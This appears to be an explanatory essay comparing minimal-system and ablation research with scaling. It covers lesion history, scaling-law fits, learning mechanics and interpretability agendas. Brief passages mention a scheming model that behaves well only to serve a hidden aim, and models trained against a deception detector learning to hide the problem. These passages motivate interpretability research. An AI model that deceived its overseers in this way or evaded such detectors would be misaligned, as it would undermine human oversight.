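# Understanding Model Capabilities Through Minimal Systems and Ablation, Compared With Scaling Up Large Models

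## What minimal systems, ablation and scaling are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. People can therefore build a network that translates, adds or reads handwriting without knowing how it does so. To find out, some researchers make the system smaller by using a tiny network, training it on an invented language, or removing part of a model. Others build larger models and measure what changes, or examine the internals of existing large models. Both groups use the word "ablation", but often for different experiments.

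### Inside a language model

Most of the evidence concerns language models, and nearly all of those are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The parameters start as random values. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more likely. Training repeats this step trillions of times.

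Training reduces a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The average over a large text measures how badly the model predicts. The loss has no term for grammar or arithmetic. A model learns to add because adding helps it predict, so the loss alone explains little about any particular skill.

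For each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information between positions. For each token, a head gives weights to the earlier tokens and copies over a weighted mix of what their positions hold. This can tell the position of a verb, for example, that its subject was plural. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on one position at a time. An MLP block in a large model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's numbers, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and writes the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

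Researchers can read out every one of a model's parameters and record the output (the "activation") of every component on any prompt, but, as Quanta Magazine reports, these numbers are not enough to explain how the model works. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the situation to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can water and weed the plant without knowing how it works.

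### Three ways to reduce a system

A minimal system is a network, task or dataset that researchers have simplified so they can study one phenomenon under full control. A toy model is a minimal system built to show one phenomenon, usually with a right answer known in advance.

The most obvious way to reduce a system is to use a smaller network. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to recognise handwritten digits with only 30 hidden units (the neurons between input and output), 20 in one layer and 10 in the next. It classified 94.6% of the test images correctly. Thirty units make only 435 pairs, so a researcher can test every unit and then every pair, which is infeasible in a model with millions of neurons.

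Researchers can also simplify the data without simplifying the network. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trains GPT-2-small, a 2019 design with about 124 million parameters, on 96 languages with specified grammars. Each language has about 4.1 million generated sentences and three models, which differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models are tested on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, and the score is how often the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The right answer is known because the grammar is specified, whereas nobody has a complete list of the rules in a corpus of real English.

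With generated data, a researcher can sometimes compute the best score any model could get. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) did this for a task in which a network labels every position in a long sequence. In one setting the best possible score was 0.976 and a trained network reached 0.967, so a better network could gain at most 0.009.

Many studies shrink the network and the data together. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) examines why a model can learn a rule during training and later lose it. It tests one causal explanation in a model of 11.5 million parameters by changing how often gendered pronouns occur in a small synthetic corpus.

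The remaining option is to remove parts of an existing network, which is ablation in its narrower sense. The network can be any size, so researchers use ablation on both toy models and the largest models they can access.

### Two experiments with one name

In a silencing ablation, researchers replace the activity of one part of a trained model and do no further training. Meyes and colleagues did this to their digit classifier by setting the incoming weights of one unit at a time to zero. Silencing one unit in the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and the network then failed on most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Silencing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mainly through errors on the digit 1. A few units had little effect, including one that lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points when silenced.

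In a transformer the operation amounts to a switch. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the attention output of a layer as

a = ξ₁h₁W₁ + ξ₂h₂W₂ + … + ξₙhₙWₙ

where hᵢ is what head i computes, Wᵢ is the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, and ξᵢ is normally 1. Setting ξᵢ to 0 removes the head's contribution, along with whatever later layers would have made of it, and changes no parameter. Zero is an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and some researchers put in the part's average activity instead (mean ablation).

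In a retraining ablation, researchers train a new model without a component, a dataset or a training step, and compare it with the full version. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) uses this method to study an odd English construction in which a singular article precedes a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". Such phrases make up about 0.02% of the utterances in BabyLM, a small training corpus. The researchers deleted them, repeated other sentences to keep the number of tokens the same, and trained new models. Those models still learned that the construction is acceptable, presumably from related patterns elsewhere in the corpus. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) measures how much withholding the training data for a skill delays that skill. The delay is predictable, and progress on the rest of the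 corpus makes up part of it.

Silencing part of a trained network shows what that network relies on, given its particular parameters, while retraining without that part shows whether a network of that design needs it to learn the task. The digit classifier relied heavily on a single unit, but a network with 19 units in that layer instead of 20 would very probably have learned the digits about as well.

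Tian ran both experiments on the same component and measured effects that differed by a factor of about eight. The network labels positions along a simulated genome, and the component is a set of blocks that let it use information from more distant positions. Deleting the blocks from the trained network lowered its accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, while a network trained without them was 4.2 points less accurate than the full one.

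The gap arose because deleting the blocks also removed the normalization layers inside them. These layers rescale activity using averages over the whole sequence, so they also provide a crude summary of distant positions. The remaining parameters had been trained with those layers in place and could not make up for their loss. A network trained without the blocks got the summary through the normalization layers it still had. When Tian repeated the comparison with normalization that takes no average along the sequence at test time, the two drops in performance differed by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

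Both experiments are called ablation. Interpretability researchers usually use the word to mean deletion, while in papers that propose a new architecture it usually means retraining. The claim "ablation shows that this part matters" is hard to interpret without knowing which experiment was run.

### Where the word comes from

Physiologists removed parts of brains long before artificial networks existed. In the early 1820s the French physiologist Marie-Jean-Pierre Flourens cut away parts of the brains of birds, rabbits and, in one experiment, a dog. When he removed the cerebellum layer by layer, the animals stumbled and walked as if drunk but seemed otherwise unaffected, and he concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement (Eling and Finger, 2019, *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*).

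Flourens was right about the cerebellum, and Franz Joseph Gall, who believed it housed the reproductive instinct, was wrong. But Gall's objection to Flourens's method, which he raised to defend his own theory, has held up much better than the theory. He argued that a function lost after a cut need not have belonged to the missing part alone, and that no surgeon can remove one part without affecting its neighbours. Tian's blocks are an example of this. A cruder problem was that Flourens's animals died soon after surgery, according to *Where did the motor function of the cerebellum come from?*, so it was hard to separate the effects of a missing cerebellum from the effects of the operation.

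Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term "ablation" to computer programs in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. Those systems combined several modules, each with its own kind of knowledge. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025), Newell reasoned that even the people who design every module often cannot tell how much each one contributes, so it makes sense to remove one and see what changes.

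Newell's condition was that the system must degrade gracefully, meaning that it keeps working, but less well, when a part is missing. If removing any part stops the whole program, the removals don't show how the parts differ. Many hand-written AI programs were too brittle for this. Neural networks usually do degrade gracefully (sometimes too gracefully, because other parts take over the work of the silenced one), so a drop of 44.5 points for one unit and 1.4 for another is some evidence of how the units differ. In current theory, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) still makes the parallel with lesion studies explicit, introducing the ablation of network components as the counterpart of damaging a brain region.

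### Scaling up

Scaling up once meant, more or less, adding parameters. It now covers several quantities that developers can raise separately:

- the number of parameters;
- the amount of training text;
- training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which for a transformer comes to roughly six per parameter per token;
- post-training, the further training that follows next-token prediction, on chosen examples, on ratings of the model's answers, or on problems whose solutions a program can check;
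- computation at answer time, when a finished model writes out a long chain of reasoning or makes many attempts before it settles on an answer.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict loss mainly from model size, data and compute. Even these three factors interact. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines the standard practice of removing low-quality web pages from training text. At low compute budgets, unfiltered text made models worse. Large models with enough training were not harmed by it, and even benefited from text considered low-quality. A claim that filtering helps is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model size and compute budget.

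### Producing a capability and explaining it

Producing a capability means having a recipe that yields a model with it. Explaining a capability means identifying what it depends on in the data, the training or the model's internal computations, and correctly predicting what would happen if any of that changed. People in the debate easily confuse these goals. A recipe can work at every size tried so far without anyone understanding the result, and a toy model can explain a capability even if it does nothing useful.

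*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical content from the training data, token by token, and trained models spanning two orders of magnitude in scale. In the largest models, the filter slowed progress on medical text by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. This result demonstrates impressive control over a capability, and partly explains the capability by showing that it depends heavily on medical text. But a developer could use the method without knowing how a model gets from a list of symptoms to a diagnosis. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that process through the computations inside the network.

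Ablation studies divide the same way. Hütten and colleagues observe that most of those in deep learning take place before training and serve to justify a design by showing that adding a new module raises the score. The term is now used so loosely that the instructions in *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that plan such studies, count changing a part as ablation, as well as removing it. Ablations done before training help people build better models, but they can be a poor guide to what a part does in the trained model.

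DETR, for example, is a transformer that finds objects in images. Its encoder processes the image and its decoder produces the detections. When its designers left out all the encoder blocks before training, average precision fell by 3.9 points. Taking predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected attention in the decoder to be the most sensitive part of the trained model and attention in the encoder the least. They then zeroed up to half of the weights in each part, chosen at random. Damaging the encoder's attention did the most harm, and damaging the decoder's self-attention did almost none.

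Researchers disagree about where explanations of capabilities will come from, and most lean towards one of four views. Some think the field should understand small systems completely first, because researchers can isolate a single cause and check that an explanation is right only in those systems. Others would build ever larger models and measure how abilities change with scale, because small systems may lack the abilities that most need explaining. A third group wants to study today's large models directly, with tools that analyze their internal activity, because these are the models people actually use. A fourth would change the training so that a model's internal structure is simple and easier to explain.

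## The case for understanding small systems first

Researchers who want to start with small systems disagree about what would count as a finished explanation. Some want to account for every part of a small trained network and then move up to a bigger one. Others don't expect to account for every part of a network of any size, so they look for mathematical laws of training that hold on average over many parts. Both groups rely on the same practical advantages of small systems.

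### What small systems make possible

Researchers can use a toy model to test their tools because it usually has a known right answer. *Not playing around*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, makes this argument for toy models of the brain. Nobody has a ground-truth account of how a large model works, so it is hard to tell whether a method for analysing one gives real insight. There is also little reason to expect a method that fails on three neurons to work on billions.

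The essay's best example is a study of ablation in which researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one neuron or one connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how a network works. They developed a method that silences combinations of parts, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. Finding the flaw in the large model first would have been much harder, because nobody knew how that model actually worked.

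Small models also need so little compute that researchers can train them many times. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, ran 100 simulations from different random starting weights to measure how far learning times differed from a formula's predictions. The study of 96 artificial languages described earlier used 288 models. Developers can't afford to do this with their largest models, so it is often unclear which details of such a model would reappear in a second training run.

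Small systems also let researchers control the data. Saxe and colleagues chose 32 uncorrelated input patterns, so only the relationship between inputs and outputs could affect what the network learned. Nobody can control text from the web this way.

The Transmitter concedes that some phenomena need a larger network. Deep vision networks, for example, seem to represent edges in early layers, then shapes, then whole objects, and the smallest toy models have too few layers for this progression.

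### Complete explanation, one size at a time

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Some researchers had by then turned to quicker, more targeted methods. Gao compares understanding to a debugger. A programmer who looks for a fault by adding print statements learns a little from each experiment and may form a misleading picture. A debugger shows the state of the running program and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. With AI models, such understanding would matter most when behaviour fits more than one explanation. For example, a model that is scheming (behaving well only to serve a hidden aim) can look just like one that behaves well for good reasons.

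Gao also expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes to the model would break it. Gao likens working without that knowledge to fixing broken software by toggling settings until it runs.

Both of these arguments are reasons to want deep understanding of a model of any size. The case for starting small is that a strict standard of understanding is hard to meet. To test an explanation of a feature, Gao would have researchers state when the feature should be active, replace its real activity with the activity their explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. The strict test for circuits is causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap in activity from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap makes no difference.

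On the strongest tests that Gao's field can devise, every existing method scores zero, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao takes this as good news, since the field can measure progress and has plenty of room to make it. But every method would also score zero if the goal were impossible. Progress on the weaker tests is better evidence for optimism. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't attempt to explain the MLP blocks. Gao and colleagues now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although only in models trained to have few connections.

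Gao proposes building an "interpretable GPT-1" next, a model like OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018, that people can understand. Studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. On this view, a method can be valuable even if it will never work on the largest models, because it may reveal patterns that recur in them. One commenter on the post would start smaller, with one-layer models, then two layers, then four.

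The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI safe, would start with even smaller models. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. Large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain one completely should be able to explain the small networks first. ARC has more or less explained a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432.

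ARC blames the neglect partly on confusion about what "full understanding" means, and offers a definition. It defines explaining a model as deducing an estimate of its accuracy from its parameters, without running it on examples. A very poor explanation would be that the model picks one of ten positions, so it should be right 10% of the time. A good explanation comes close to the true accuracy without relying on unexplained coincidences. ARC measures the remaining surprise in bits, and calls the understanding full if the surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model.

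### The objection from detail

The most serious objection to this programme comes from a commenter on Gao's post, who thinks full understanding is unattainable if it means that some person can answer any question about a model. The commenter's reason is that the world is very detailed, models inherit much of that detail, and no human can hold all of it in mind.

The commenter argues that looking up only the details relevant to each question can't guarantee an answer, because a guarantee requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. The person would therefore need the rest of the detail too. A defender could settle for good heuristic arguments instead. The commenter was once more hopeful about this, but models turn out to contain parts that take over when another part fails, and attention heads that push against the answer the model eventually gives. Even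 a reasonable account of the main parts can then make wrong predictions. The commenter also questions why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to do better than rough methods.

This objection to the literal goal seems right, at least for models that have absorbed a large part of the web. It is a weaker objection to the research itself. The commenter likes most of the work and expects much of it to carry over to future systems. Another commenter replies that more modest methods can achieve only so much. They usually produce a warning signal, such as a detector for deception, and if developers train or select models to avoid triggering it, they may get models that hide the problem better. Someone who understands the cause of the problem could fix it directly. The same commenter would judge a research agenda by whether it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps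 with a great deal of AI labour.

ARC avoids the problem in a different way, by not requiring explanations that a person can understand. It wants algorithms that produce the estimate from a network's structure, and describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as "interpretability". ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that estimates a wide network's average output without running the network, and does so more accurately than sampling. This is an early step, because the networks are untrained and have random weights. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the search for such explanations "an ambitious bet".

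### Laws of training instead of a list of parts

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare a fully detailed theory to a map at the full resolution of the world, which would be as large as the world and of little use. They want a theory that predicts aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the overall shape of a network's internal representations, from the rule that changes the weights. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that deal with motion. Statistical mechanics can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and they hope to do something similar for networks with billions of weights.

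Proponents of this approach are optimistic because researchers know the exact rule that updates each weight and can record every value during training. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary, notes that physics developed in the opposite order, with people discovering special cases long before the underlying laws. Deep learning is difficult to understand because the known rule applies to an enormous number of weights that all affect one another.

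Simon and colleagues collect five kinds of evidence that simple laws exist anyway:

- simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly;
- limits, such as infinite width, in which the mathematics becomes easier;
- simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws;
- theories of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the size of each update;
- behaviours that recur across very different networks and datasets.

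### A network simple enough to solve

The smallest interesting example has one input x, two weights a and b, and the output

y = abx

Suppose the right answer is always sx, where s is a positive number. A single weight could do this job, so the second adds nothing to what the network can compute. But it completely changes how the network learns. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

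L = ½(s − ab)²

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and faster where the loss is steeper. With very small steps this gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

The term in brackets is the remaining error, so each weight moves at a speed equal to the error times the other weight. If both weights start near zero, both move slowly, even though the error is at its largest. Growth in either weight speeds up the other, until the error is nearly gone and both stop.

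If the weights start out equal they stay equal, and the product u = ab follows

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab) = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room. Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the starting value of u. Take s = 1 and let both weights start at 0.01, so that u₀ = 0.0001. After 2.3 units of time u has reached only 0.01, and the loss has fallen by about 2%. It takes 3.5 units for u to reach 0.1, but only another 2.2 to go from there to 0.9. With starting weights ten times smaller, the wait is 2.3 units longer and the rise takes just as long as before. A network with one weight, y = θx, has no such plateau. Starting from zero, it learns fastest at the very beginning and gets a tenth of the way in 0.1 units.

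The loss of the two-weight network barely changes at first and then drops quickly, although the same equation holds throughout. Saxe and colleagues showed that a larger linear network, given suitable starting weights, splits into many independent copies of this system. Each copy learns one pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs, and stronger patterns take proportionally less time. If two patterns have strengths 1 and 0.25 and both start at u₀ = 0.0001, the network has learned less than 1% of the weaker pattern by the time it has learned 90% of the stronger one, so the loss falls in steps.

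Useful networks are nonlinear, so these results may only partly apply to them. Saxe and colleagues trained a nonlinear network on the same task and found their formula a reasonable approximation, but warned that the match probably depends on the task. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test with a nonlinear two-layer network. The network had to learn many skills, some of which came up far more often than others. Each skill involved deciding whether certain digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The researchers fitted a version of the formula to the first skill, and it then closely predicted when the network would learn the others. However, the formula had the skills built in, while the network had to discover them. The formula also doesn't explain how the network computes the answer, only when it learns each skill.

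*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) analyses networks with very many inputs and finds that when the starting weights are small, the weights align in a first phase and the loss falls in a second. The delay before the second phase grows logarithmically as the starting weights shrink, as in the two-weight example.

### How far the other evidence goes

An infinitely wide network is simple in a similar way to a small system, because researchers can describe its neurons as a population rather than one by one. Simon and colleagues report that such networks train in one of two ways, depending on how the output is scaled. In the "lazy" regime, each weight barely moves, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in output. In the "rich" regime, the internal features change to fit the data. Many theorists suspect that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, which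 Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. The hypothesis would be wrong if being finite gave networks a general advantage that they couldn't get any other way.

One empirical law is that when typical networks process the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss rises during training to about 2/η and then stays close to that value. Here η is the learning rate, the size of each update relative to the slope. If a weight sits in a valley with curvature c, each step multiplies its distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. When c exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Theorists have a good account of why the curvature stops rising there, but can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks. Scaling laws have a similar gap, since no theory can reliably predict their exponents from the data and the architecture.

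The theory of hyperparameters has produced the most useful results. If developers double both the learning rate and the number of examples per update, and halve the number of updates, training often follows nearly the same path. Other rules let them choose a learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one.

As an example of recurring behaviour, Simon and colleagues point to image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This similarity suggests a common cause, which might be simpler than any one of the networks. They also cite evidence that different models develop similar internal representations, though how similar these appear depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

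### Physics without the biology

Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to replace mechanistic interpretability. They compare their own work to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and tests of a model's behaviour to psychology. The study of features and circuits deals with meaning, which is hard to express in equations. For example, it would be hard to write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. Learning mechanics could still help by working out when the assumptions of interpretability hold, such as the assumption that a circuit occupies only a few parts of a network. It could also explain how training produces a circuit, much as evolution explains the anatomy that biologists find.

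In *Quick paper review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer is unimpressed by the applications so far and thinks the field has mostly explained facts people already knew. The reviewer thinks even the rules for reusing hyperparameters could have come from experiments or toy models. Deep learning engineers told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models. In the comments, the reviewer adds that small toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because they led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading developer uses in production.

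The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of identifying the algorithm a particular network has learned. This limits its use for safety. The equation for y = abx predicts when a network will learn a skill, but someone auditing a model for hidden aims needs to know what the model has learned. Gao and ARC are pursuing the right goal for that purpose, even if they are much further from reaching it.

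Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic ones. This is in tension with the argument that a method which fails on toy models probably won't work on large ones. That argument is sound for a tool meant to find the mechanism inside a given network, since a network whose mechanism is already known is the fairest test of it. But a law about averages over thousands of neurons may fail for three neurons and still be correct, just as the gas laws fail for three molecules. Still, unless theorists specify beforehand which networks a law covers, they can dismiss any small experiment that contradicts it as a special case, and lose the easiest way to find out that they are wrong.

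## The case for learning from ever larger models

Supporters of scaling think the way to find out what neural networks can do is to build larger ones and measure them. They first argued this from the history of AI. Their case became much stronger once researchers found formulas that predict a model's loss before anyone trains it.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation far outperform methods built on human knowledge. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers usually work as if the amount they have were fixed. If it were, adding expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. The knowledge helps at first, and researchers enjoy adding it, but once much more computation becomes available, a simpler program that can use it performs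 better.

In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Go followed 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. (The speech systems for which Newell proposed ablation were of this knowledge-based kind.)

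Sutton chose the examples, so they don't show how often the lesson fails. Modern vision networks also still use some built-in human knowledge, such as convolution, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. But language models have since become a bigger success for general methods than anything in the essay.

Most of the essay is advice about building AI, but some of it also applies to understanding AI. Sutton thinks that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world is, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them and work instead on methods that discover this complexity. The commenter who doubted that anyone could hold a whole model in mind gave a similar reason. Simon and colleagues' search for laws of training is one way to follow Sutton's advice.

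### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. The design was much the same, but GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had built in. The essayist Gwern Branwen took this as evidence for an old idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong version of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that can grow, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Branwen attributed a weaker version to the AI company DeepMind, which expected to invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind and then scale up each part.

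Branwen argues that a larger network can do more than memorise better because networks learn the simplest solution that predicts their data. If a network is trained on only a few thousand sums, storing the answers takes less space than representing a general method of addition. Text from the whole internet contains far too many sums to store, so the general method becomes the simplest way to predict them. A small model, or one trained on little data, may never learn that method. If this is right, small experiments can be misleading, because they show the shortcuts that networks use before they have the size and data to learn general methods.

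Branwen also describes an argument that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. A program that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character (loss in bits uses base-2 logarithms). Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words and their associations reduces it to about 2. People's loss is about 0.7 bits. To get from 2 bits to 0.7, a model has to keep track of which characters in a story are alive, or work out what happens to ice cream in a freezer.

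Branwen thought this was logically sound but had never found it convincing, because learning to reason this way might have required more text than exists, or models might have used up their capacity on surface details. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because its loss fell about as far as the trend from smaller models implied. Branwen also asked whether people would soon be discussing models 100 times larger, trained on video and images as well as text, at the core of agents that plan and act. Branwen answered "Roughly, yes" in a note added in 2025.

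### Formulas for the loss

The trend came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out of the count the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. When the models had plenty of data and training time, the loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. This is a power law, so each doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The loss followed similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Gains from compute are therefore steady but expensive. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times.

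The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This result appeals to supporters of scaling because it means that a few totals predict the loss and most design details can be ignored.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their scaling laws that developers with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems to contradict the exponents, because the one for data is larger. But larger models learn more from each token, so they need less text to reach a given loss. Developers then built models with 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters and trained each on roughly 300 billion tokens.

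### Why compute should buy both size and data

That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. The formula has three terms:

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which would still be uncertain because people's writing is not fully predictable.
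- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, even with perfect training.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

A and B set how large the last two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink. The published fit was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants were off. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

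L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fitting program stopped too early, as the 2022 team later confirmed, and rounding the exponents made the errors worse. The new constants are uncertain too, especially B, which has a standard error of 1,293.

DeepMind's model Gopher makes a good worked example. It had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With the 2022 constants, N^0.34 is about 7,800, so its size term is 406.4/7,800, or 0.052. Hoffmann and colleagues spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two sets of constants give these predictions:

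| | Gopher, 2022 constants | Chinchilla, 2022 constants | Gopher, 2024 constants | Chinchilla, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size term (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Both versions favour the smaller model, although the newer constants cut its predicted advantage by more than half. Gopher's weakness was its data term, which even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would not have reduced.

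The formula also gives the best split. Training compute is about 6ND, so at a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger can train on only about 1% fewer tokens. The size term then shrinks by about α% and the data term grows by about β%. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With the 2024 constants, the two sides come to 0.017 and 0.048 for Gopher, so it was much too large for its compute budget. For Chinchilla, both sides come to 0.028. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best model size and the best amount of text grow at nearly the same rate. With four times the compute, the best model should have about twice the parameters and train on about twice the text, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the other two methods in the same paper.

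The ratio of 20 has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 paper was ambiguous about its models' parameter counts, by up to 15.2%, but that this made no meaningful difference to the result. However, the ratio accounts only for the compute used in training. Smaller models take less compute to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may do better to train a smaller model on more text than the ratio suggests.

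Kaplan and colleagues reached a different answer partly because of how they lowered the learning rate. They used one long schedule for every run and used the losses partway through as the results for shorter training. A model stopped partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so their data understated what short training could achieve. Many of their models were also very small, which makes extrapolating to large ones risky.

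Chinchilla was a real test of the formula, because its builders used it to choose the model's size. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. The comparison with Gopher doesn't perfectly isolate the formula's effect, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and stored its weights more precisely during training. These changes helped when a model of 680 million parameters was retrained with and without them.

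### Where scaling had led by late 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture and animation, and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

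Other tests are less flattering. The research organisation Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

These results show that scaling in the broad sense has brought very large gains. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because several things changed at once. Fable 5 worked with a second agent that inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. It could also spend up to $150 per project, while the other models in its round had a limit of $50. The index's creators think the extra money led to better work because of the inspections.

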